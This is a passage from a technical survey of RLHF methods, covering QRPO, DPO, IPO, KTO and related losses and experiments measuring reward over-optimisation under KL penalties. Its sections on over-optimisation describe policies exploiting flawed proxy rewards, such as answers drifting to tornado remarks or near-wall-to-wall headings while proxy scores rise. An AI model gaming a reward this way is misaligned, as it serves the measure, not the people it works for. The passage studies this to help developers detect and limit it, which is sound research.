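Training on pairs can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy usually writes programs that pass 20 tests out of 100, and the dataset pairs a program that passes 90 with one that passes 70. Learning from either would improve the policy, but DPO pushes the probability of the second down. If the two programs instead pass 5 and 2 tests, DPO pushes the probability of the first up, although it is worse than what the policy usually writes. Matrenok and colleagues call these dynamics conflicting and connect them with the falling likelihood of chosen responses under DPO.

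### The cost of estimating Z(x)

The optimal policy under the penalised objective satisfies

β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x).

The right-hand side could serve as a target for a single response. A program would adjust the policy to reduce the squared difference between this target and β times the policy's current log-ratio. The response could come from any source and wouldn't need to be paired with another. But the target includes Z(x), which cancels in DPO.

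Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y) / β) over the reference model's responses, so the obvious approach is to sample some responses and take the average. Matrenok and colleagues show why this fails when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With n samples, the error in the estimate of β · log Z(x) is about

(β / √n) · √(exp(s² / β²) − 1).

If s is 1 and β is 0.1, the exponential is exp(100). "Quantile Reward Policy Optimization" puts the number of samples needed for each prompt at about 10^40, but exp(100) is closer to 10^43. Nearly all of the average comes from rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in 10^23 responses. A sample of any feasible size would miss them and badly underestimate Z(x).

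The figure depends heavily on the ratio of s to β. If both are 1, a hundred samples give an error of only 0.13. For normal rewards, the optimal policy's average reward is s²/β above the reference model's, which is one standard deviation when s and β are both 1, and ten when β is reduced to 0.1. The enormous estimate describes an optimum that training would hardly reach. But developers do use small values of β, and a badly wrong target would misdirect training long before the policy reached that optimum.

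### Cancelling, learning or ignoring the constant

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, still trains on pairs but uses their scores. It fits the difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, to the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO, but REBEL retains the size of the reward gap. It still discards the overall level of the two scores.

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns the missing constant. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, wanted to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users leave on single responses, which are much more plentiful than paid comparisons. They also expected comparisons to become harder to make as models improve and both responses are strong. DRO trains a second network, V(x), to stand in for β · log Z(x), and minimises

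½ · [r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]²

over both networks together. V(x) resembles the baseline in PPO, but removing it would do more than add noise. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only when the policy itself generates the responses, and here they come from a fixed dataset.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the true constant are the only solution if the dataset covers every response the reference model can give. User ratings usually cover one response per prompt, and any value of V(x) can fit a single response because the log-ratio can make up the difference. DRO therefore depends on the second network generalising well from other prompts. DRO did better than KTO in their tests on T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but it brings back the second network that GRPO was designed to remove from PPO.

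Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. It borrows from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. Training pushes the log-ratio above a reference point for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. The push weakens as the log-ratio moves further past that point. According to *Humanline* (2025), the reference point's only role is to control this weakening.

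Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same Z(x) for every prompt in a batch. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1, a thumbs-down is worth 0, and β is 0.5. On an easy question where 99% of the reference model's responses earn a thumbs-up, Z(x) is 7.3 and a liked response should become only about 1% more likely. On a hard question where 1% do, Z(x) is 1.06 and a liked response should become about seven times as likely. Both liked responses have the same label, and KTO has no prompt-specific constant to distinguish the two cases.

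### Replacing the reward with a quantile

QRPO changes the reward so that Z(x) can be calculated exactly. Matrenok and colleagues start from the fact that Z(x) depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed. They then replace each reward with its quantile:

q(x, y) = the share of the reference model's responses to x that score no higher than y.

If the original rewards take many different values, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of its responses are in the bottom tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. The average of exp(q / β) over this even spread is

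Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t / β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

This is the same for every prompt and every reward model. The loss for one response is then

[q(x, y) − β · log Z − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]².

For a response at the 90th percentile with β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β · log Z is 0.77, so the target is 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13. Dividing by β gives a log-ratio of 1.3, so the response should become 3.7 times as likely as under the reference model. Training raises the response's probability until it reaches that level, and would lower it if it went too far.

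| Quantile of the response | Target probability relative to the reference model, β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1/15 | 2 × 10^−20 |
| 0.90 | 3.7 times | 1/220 |
| 0.99 | 9 times | 37 times |
| 1.00 | 10 times | 100 times |

At β = 0.1, QRPO makes responses above a quantile of 0.77 more likely and the rest less likely. If the two responses in a pair have quantiles of 0.98 and 0.85, it raises both probabilities, by factors of 8.2 and 2.2. If the quantiles are 0.30 and 0.10, it lowers both. This answers the objection about conflicting updates. Because each response has its own target, QRPO also separates the two policies that DPO's loss could not separate, one with log-ratios of +1 and −1 and the other with −4 and −6.

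At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's responses have an average quantile of 0.90, at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. Matrenok and colleagues note that this policy closely resembles one that samples 1/β + 1 responses, here 11, and keeps the best. Because quantiles always run from 0 to 1, a value of β has the same meaning with any reward model, unlike in ordinary RLHF.

Before training, the program estimates the quantile by sampling n responses from the reference model and scoring them. The standard error for a response at quantile q is √(q(1 − q)/n). With ten samples and a response at the 90th percentile, this is 0.095, which becomes an error of 0.95 in the log-ratio, compared with a target of 1.3. The estimate is rough, but drawing ten samples per prompt is practical.

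### A quantile is a comparison

QRPO's labels are absolute, since a reward model or a set of tests scores each response separately. Its update is also absolute, because each response moves toward its own target regardless of the other scores in the batch. But its reward is relative, because it is a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that a response matches or beats. QRPO makes this comparison before training begins.

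QRPO gives a response at the 90th percentile the same target whether the reference model's answers to that prompt are excellent or poor. The target therefore reflects only how the response compares with what the reference model usually produces, not how good it is. That is enough to avoid the conflicting updates, but it discards much of the information in the score, including the size of the gaps between responses. If the best program passes 90 tests, its quantile is 1 whether the next best passes 89 or 10.

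Quantiles depend only on the order of the responses, so rankings could replace scores. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open Swiss language models, uses this property for controversial topics. A language model rated responses from 1 to 9 against a charter of principles, then ranked the five best by comparing them in pairs. The developers trained on the results with QRPO.

The formula for Z also assumes few ties, which rules out plain right-or-wrong rewards. If the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time, every right answer has a quantile of 1 and every wrong one 0.7, so the quantiles are no longer evenly spread. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for rewards with few possible values but leave testing it to future work. They also acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the policy is far better than the reference model, because nearly everything it writes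 then has a quantile close to 1. They suggest updating the reference model and measuring the quantiles again.

### Results on chat

Matrenok and colleagues compared their method with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two chat datasets. They tried the same number of settings for each method, training 225 models per method, including those for a coding task. They chose the best model of each kind on half of the held-out prompts and reported reward scores on the other half.

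AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to 805 questions over GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
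| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO has a modest lead with Llama and is roughly tied with Mistral. Its advantage on Magpie-Air can't come from richer rewards, because the researchers estimated each quantile from a single response by the reference model. The quantile was therefore 1 if the training response did at least as well as that response and 0 if it did worse, which is a pairwise comparison against a fixed response. Sampling more responses from the reference model helped when the training responses also came from that model, but made little difference on Magpie-Air's own responses, which came from a stronger model.

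The best chat results also came from settings in which QRPO behaves much like DPO. The Magpie-Air responses that DPO would treat as chosen have an average quantile of 0.91, and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, QRPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. At β = 0.01 or below, both became less likely. The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used a β of 0.0003. Matrenok and colleagues say this kind of training relies on the policy generalising toward better responses, with no control over where the lost probability goes. They saw models trained this way improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and they advise against it for training meant to cover many tasks. QRPO's theoretical advantage over DPO therefore applies at larger values of β than those that gave the best chat results.

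### Length bias

Training on preferences tends to reward long answers. To test for this, Matrenok and colleagues plotted each answer's implicit reward against how much longer it was than the starting model's answers to the same prompt. With DPO, longer answers had higher implicit rewards. SimPO's answers were shorter overall, but the trend was just as strong. QRPO and REBEL showed hardly any trend.

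The reward model in these experiments, ArmoRM, had been trained to counteract length bias. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that its scores reflect this correction and that converting them into preferences loses it. REBEL's result shows that the benefit doesn't require learning from single responses, because REBEL also learns from pairs but uses the difference between their scores.

The absence of a trend doesn't guarantee short answers, either. For Llama on UltraFeedback, correcting for length lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8% and raised DPO's from 34.3% to 39.4%. A drop that large suggests QRPO's answers were considerably longer.

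### Results on LeetCode

The argument for absolute scores is stronger for code than for chat, because the share of tests a program passes has an obvious meaning. Matrenok and colleagues trained on about 2,600 programming problems from the website LeetCode, with a median of 100 tests each. They first trained the Llama model on correct solutions, then sampled 20 programs per problem. QRPO used all 20 to estimate quantiles, while the other methods learned from ten random pairs. The researchers used half of the 228 held-out problems to choose settings and the other half for the reported result.

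| Method | Average share of tests passed, first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| After training on correct solutions | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 30.1% | 26.1% |
| DPO | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 31.6% | 32.7% |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points in the second half, or about three problems out of 114, but has no lead in the first half. The published error bars, 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, come from sampling the same trained models three times, so they don't include the variation from retraining the models or choosing other problems. There is good evidence that QRPO works on this task, but only weak evidence that it works better than DPO.

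REBEL's result weakens the argument that pairs fail because they discard information. REBEL uses the difference in how many tests two programs passed, which DPO doesn't, yet it scored 4.1 points lower than DPO. Other features of the losses, or how well their settings suited the task, evidently mattered at least as much as this extra information.

### From Apertus to Apertus 1.5

The largest test outside the original paper is in *Apertus*, which compares QRPO with DPO, both adjusted for response length. The two did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one, so the developers adopted it for both. They don't report how much better it did on the larger model. The test isn't fully independent, because the Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, also supported the work on QRPO.

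The choice of data makes the result harder to interpret. Each prompt had one response that scored above all ten samples from the starting model and one that scored below the 20th percentile of those samples. The two responses were therefore almost never both better or both worse than the model's usual output, so avoiding conflicting pairs probably isn't what helped QRPO at 70 billion parameters.

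The successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), went back to DPO. 24 models of very different sizes generated responses, and a language model scored each one from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Although the developers had absolute scores for every response, they chose to turn them into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They trained the larger model on these pairs, then trained both sizes on new pairs built the same way from the policy's current responses, scored for helpfulness alone. The average score on their development tests rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. These results can't show whether DPO works better than QRPO, because the data, the judge and the starting models had also changed.

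### Learning from two weak responses

*Apertus 1.5* justifies its pairing rule partly with the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the gap between two responses matters more than the quality of either. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested pairs in which both responses are worse than what the policy can already produce, a situation that Matrenok and colleagues regard as a weakness of pairs. They removed all UltraFeedback responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

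| Model | Before training | Imitating the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the better of two weak responses made the models worse, but learning to prefer it over the worse one made them slightly better. In a full training recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to write and judge the responses. DPO apparently learns the direction from worse to better and continues along it, so an update that favours a poor response isn't necessarily harmful.

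Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the risk. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three sections to answers with two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections left it at 6.1. The researchers had defined more sections as better, so 81.1 was a success by their measure. But a person who prefers three sections to two may not want eighty, and the pair doesn't show where to stop.

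Learning from each response separately isn't an advantage by itself. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compared eight training losses. DPO and three others that contrast the two responses in a pair mostly scored higher than the four that treat the chosen and rejected responses separately. Those four lacked QRPO's exact constant, so the comparison doesn't show how QRPO would have done.

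## Experiments that measured over-optimisation under different KL penalties

Pairs, groups and single scores are all imperfect training signals, and most methods that use them rely on the KL penalty coefficient β to limit over-optimisation. To test how well this works, researchers train many policies that differ in β or length of training, and evaluate each one with a more trustworthy measure than the proxy reward.

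### A gold reward model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI reported the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Stiennon and colleagues had already measured one over-optimisation curve using human judges, but a systematic study would have needed far more human labels. Gao and colleagues therefore treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth.

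Gao, Schulman and Hilton sampled pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts and always labelled the one that the gold reward model scored higher as the winner. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

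The experiments used two methods of optimisation, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats.

One prompt was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the responses, the best of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Because scores on single prompts are this erratic, the trend is clear only in averages over many prompts.

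### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues set the reference model's average reward to zero and plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. The a term makes the gold reward rise at first, and the b term eventually makes it fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gold reward falls back to zero, losing all its gains, at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

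The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The two coefficients reflect different kinds of mistake in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. A response with a proxy score 2 above average then has an expected gold score 1 above average, because on average half of its apparent advantage is noise. A response with a proxy score 4 above average has an expected gold score 2 above average, so harder selection still helps. This kind of noise slows the rise in gold reward but can't make it fall.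 Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to mistakes that grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

For reinforcement learning, the same coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, while the coefficient *b* shrank steadily as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance at any size. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

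### A penalty that acted like early stopping

All those PPO runs had β = 0. Gao and colleagues also varied β in runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A larger β made the KL divergence level off sooner. But when they plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence, the runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

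The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected in theory, because the optimal policy under the penalised objective earns the most proxy reward possible for its divergence. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two was wider with the penalty than without it. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

In a simplified form of training, early stopping can have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose there is no penalty, and each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 · r(x, y)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After ten updates the factors have multiplied to exp(r(x, y)), which gives exactly the optimal policy for β = 1. After a hundred, the policy is optimal for β = 0.1. Choosing β and choosing when to stop therefore select from the same series of policies. In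 the airport example, the average true worth of the answers peaks at about 0.40 after eight updates and drops to 0.20 by the hundredth. PPO's updates to a neural network are much less regular, so for PPO the equivalence is an experimental finding and might not hold in other settings.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which slows its drift from the reference model even when β is zero. The experiment therefore compared PPO's built-in limit alone with that limit plus the KL penalty. They didn't know why the built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

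Experiments that use a gold model leave out another source of error, since labels may not reflect what people want. The summarisation policies of Ziegler and colleagues learned from human labels to copy whole sentences, and those labels would have counted as correct here.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

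Some of that divergence has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the policy always opens with "Sure". This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than the divergence from choosing the best of 1,000 responses. An important change can also add little divergence. Raising the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds only about 0.04 nats, if the other answers keep their relative probabilities.

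When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher gold peak. They conclude that KL divergence measures optimisation well within one method but is poor for comparing methods. It may still work for comparing closely related methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty for PPO and another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the two reached very similar reward-model scores at the same divergence. The experiment had no gold reward, however, so the two algorithms could still differ in how much they over-optimise.

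### When DPO's constraint vanishes

In DPO, β is part of the loss, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it restrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred. When a preference is certain, these log-odds are infinite, so no finite penalty can balance them.

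Take two responses that the reference model produces equally often, and let p be the share of judges who prefer the first. Under DPO, the optimal policy's odds of giving the first response are

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

As p approaches 1 the odds go to infinity, whatever the value of β. The researchers' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, and the optimal odds become

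exp((p − 0.5) / β),

if the pairs that judges compare come from the same two equally likely responses. The table gives the resulting probability of the preferred response, which is 50% under the reference model.

| Judges who prefer it | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

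With β = 10, DPO barely moves the policy for an 80% preference but moves it entirely to the preferred response for a unanimous one. Most datasets hold one judgement per pair, so recorded preferences are usually unanimous even though real ones seldom are. Even with three judges per pair, if 80% of people prefer one response, all three judges will choose it 51% of the time.

For a recorded pair, IPO minimises

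[log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) − 1/(2β)]².

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between the log-ratios is 5. Its loss rises again if the gap grows beyond that, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Standard RLHF should have the same problem, since a reward model fitted perfectly to unanimous pairs would also need infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids this in practice because reward models underfit. Regularisation keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

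IPO controls only the gap between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that this doesn't keep the policy near the reference model. As with DPO, both responses in a pair can lose probability without changing the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. When one response beat all the others, DPO gave it all the probability at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β rose.

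### DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β

DPO has no separate proxy reward to over-optimise, so it wasn't obvious that its policies would show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through the data, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC. SLiC widens the gap between two responses' log-ratios until β times that gap reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and loss. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 judged the policy's summaries better than those in the dataset.

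With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies with a weak constraint did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. A policy can therefore over-optimise before it has seen any pair twice, so memorisation through repetition can't fully explain the decline. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, with a standard error of about 3 points, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a different model, Gemma2-2B, and a dataset of dialogues.

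The smallest models drifted furthest at a given β and began to over-optimise almost at once. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered but that larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. The two results can be consistent because in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and over-optimised less. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This supports the argument for giving the gap a fixed target, since nearly every preference in such data looks certain. It isn't conclusive, because β has a different meaning in each loss, and IPO's policies may have been better partly because they had moved less. SLiC also complicates the explanation, because it too stops increasing the gap at a finite value, yet it behaved much like DPO. One possible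 reason is that SLiC, unlike IPO, doesn't pull a gap back when it overshoots.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning to these win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the 2022 curve. The rise and fall therefore also occurs in DPO, but we can't tell from these data which formula describes it.

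A developer can't easily find the peak from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, which came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures. The training loss predicted the win rate no better. Win rates rose at first as the chosen summaries became less likely, and fell only when the drop in likelihood continued, so a drop alone wasn't a clear warning sign.

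Length explains part of the decline in win rate, as DPO policies tend to write longer responses as training goes on. But penalising length changed the relation between divergence and win rate without removing the decline, and may have made it worse. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three losses moved much of the probability to sequences outside the data, with similar trends at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

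### Larger judges and more comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the same pattern with stronger models. They trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of responses throughout training. A proxy judge with up to 14 billion parameters chose the better story in each pair. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of held-out vote rankings.

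In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the gold judge's rating of the policy climbed to 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by the end. That drop means the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its final version. Training on the current policy's own responses, with β at its default of 0.02, didn't prevent the decline.

That proxy judge reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. Judges of this kind were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy with the highest peak rating had trained against a judge that answered immediately. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The result shows that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a policy is optimised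 against it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

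The first limit, K, comes from the KL divergence that selection requires. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log n. This accounts for the early rise in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, which was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further drift can't increase the gold reward. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

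To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimised with best-of-n and by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt to approximate the optimal policy under the penalised objective. With both methods, the best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The researchers trained no policies, so they did not test the law under the wasted drift that PPO produces. The law still suggests that a suitable β depends on how much data the reward model was trained on, and that a value taken from another project may be wrong for this reason alone.

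### Correcting the reward model

If over-optimisation happens because the policy leaves the region where the reward model is accurate, another remedy is to move that region, usually by collecting new labels on the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients a and b stay the same, the gold reward rises by b · d · log k. The term in a doesn't change, because new labels of the same quality contain the same noise.

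Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of this benefit without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, but give each pair the weight

[π(y_c|x) · π(y_r|x)] / [π_ref(y_c|x) · π_ref(y_r|x)].

Pairs that the current policy is likely to produce then count for more, so a reward model too simple to be right about every pair will fit these more closely than the others. In the experiments, the researchers retrained the reward model this way after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also made the current policy the new reference model, so that the penalty kept the policy near the responses the retrained reward model was meant to handle.

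The table gives the share of Reddit summaries that an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred to the dataset's own summaries. The last column shows results for three stages of training, each with its own reward model.

| Policy | Starting model | DPO | PPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
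| Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 79.8% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The gains over PPO were smaller on a chatbot task, about 3 points for each of two models.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether tuning β alone could match their corrected method. With Pythia 1B, tuning raised PPO's gold score, but no value of β matched the corrected method, either in best score or in score at a given KL divergence. They hadn't tuned β for the corrected method, which makes the comparison more convincing.

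The reward model's contribution is less clear. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference model but keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's improvement over PPO. The weights were also much milder than the formula suggests. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into 1.02. Different settings for the weights gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern, so single runs can easily differ by a few points. The experiment shows that the whole procedure beats a tuned penalty, but the benefit of reweighting alone is uncertain. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise found that lowering β during training beat a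 fixed β but didn't match resetting the reference model.

### What the penalty can prevent

"The KL penalty prevents over-optimisation" can mean that a run with the penalty ends with a better policy than the same run without it. This is often true, because training without the penalty may move the policy far past the peak, and a suitable β can stop it sooner. InstructGPT got its best results at a small but non-zero β, which is consistent with this reading.

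The phrase can also mean that the penalty produces a better policy than stopping an unpenalised run at the best moment. Gao and colleagues looked for this advantage and didn't find it, but they used only one set of PPO hyperparameters. The later experiments don't settle the question, because they mostly compare penalties of different strengths or replace the penalty with something else.

Even under the first meaning, developers have to find the peak. The proxy reward keeps rising past it, so they have to judge the quality of policies at several values of β, much as they would at several stopping times. With PPO, the policy's divergence from the reference model can level off if the penalty is strong enough, so the exact stopping time matters less. In the DPO runs on Reddit summaries, however, divergence was still growing at the end of training, so both β and the stopping time mattered.

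A KL penalty also doesn't correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that a policy kept near the reference model still maximises the same flawed proxy. In the airport example, no value of β raises the average true worth above about 0.40. If the reward model scored the invented timetable at its true worth of 0.2 instead of 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 would have an average true worth of 0.55, with about a third of the KL divergence.

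## How GRPO estimates its KL penalty

The usual GRPO code estimates the KL divergence correctly but uses the wrong gradient, so training converges to a different policy from the one that maximises the penalised objective. Varying β in this code therefore doesn't show the effect of the KL penalty in the formula.

### Three estimates from samples

Like Z(x), the KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so no program can compute it exactly. A program can compute the divergence for a single token by comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, though this takes a lot of memory. But the divergence for whole responses averages those values over every text the policy might write, so programs estimate it from sampled responses.

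Write ℓ for a response's log-ratio and u for the inverse ratio, π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ² / 2

k3 = ℓ + u − 1.

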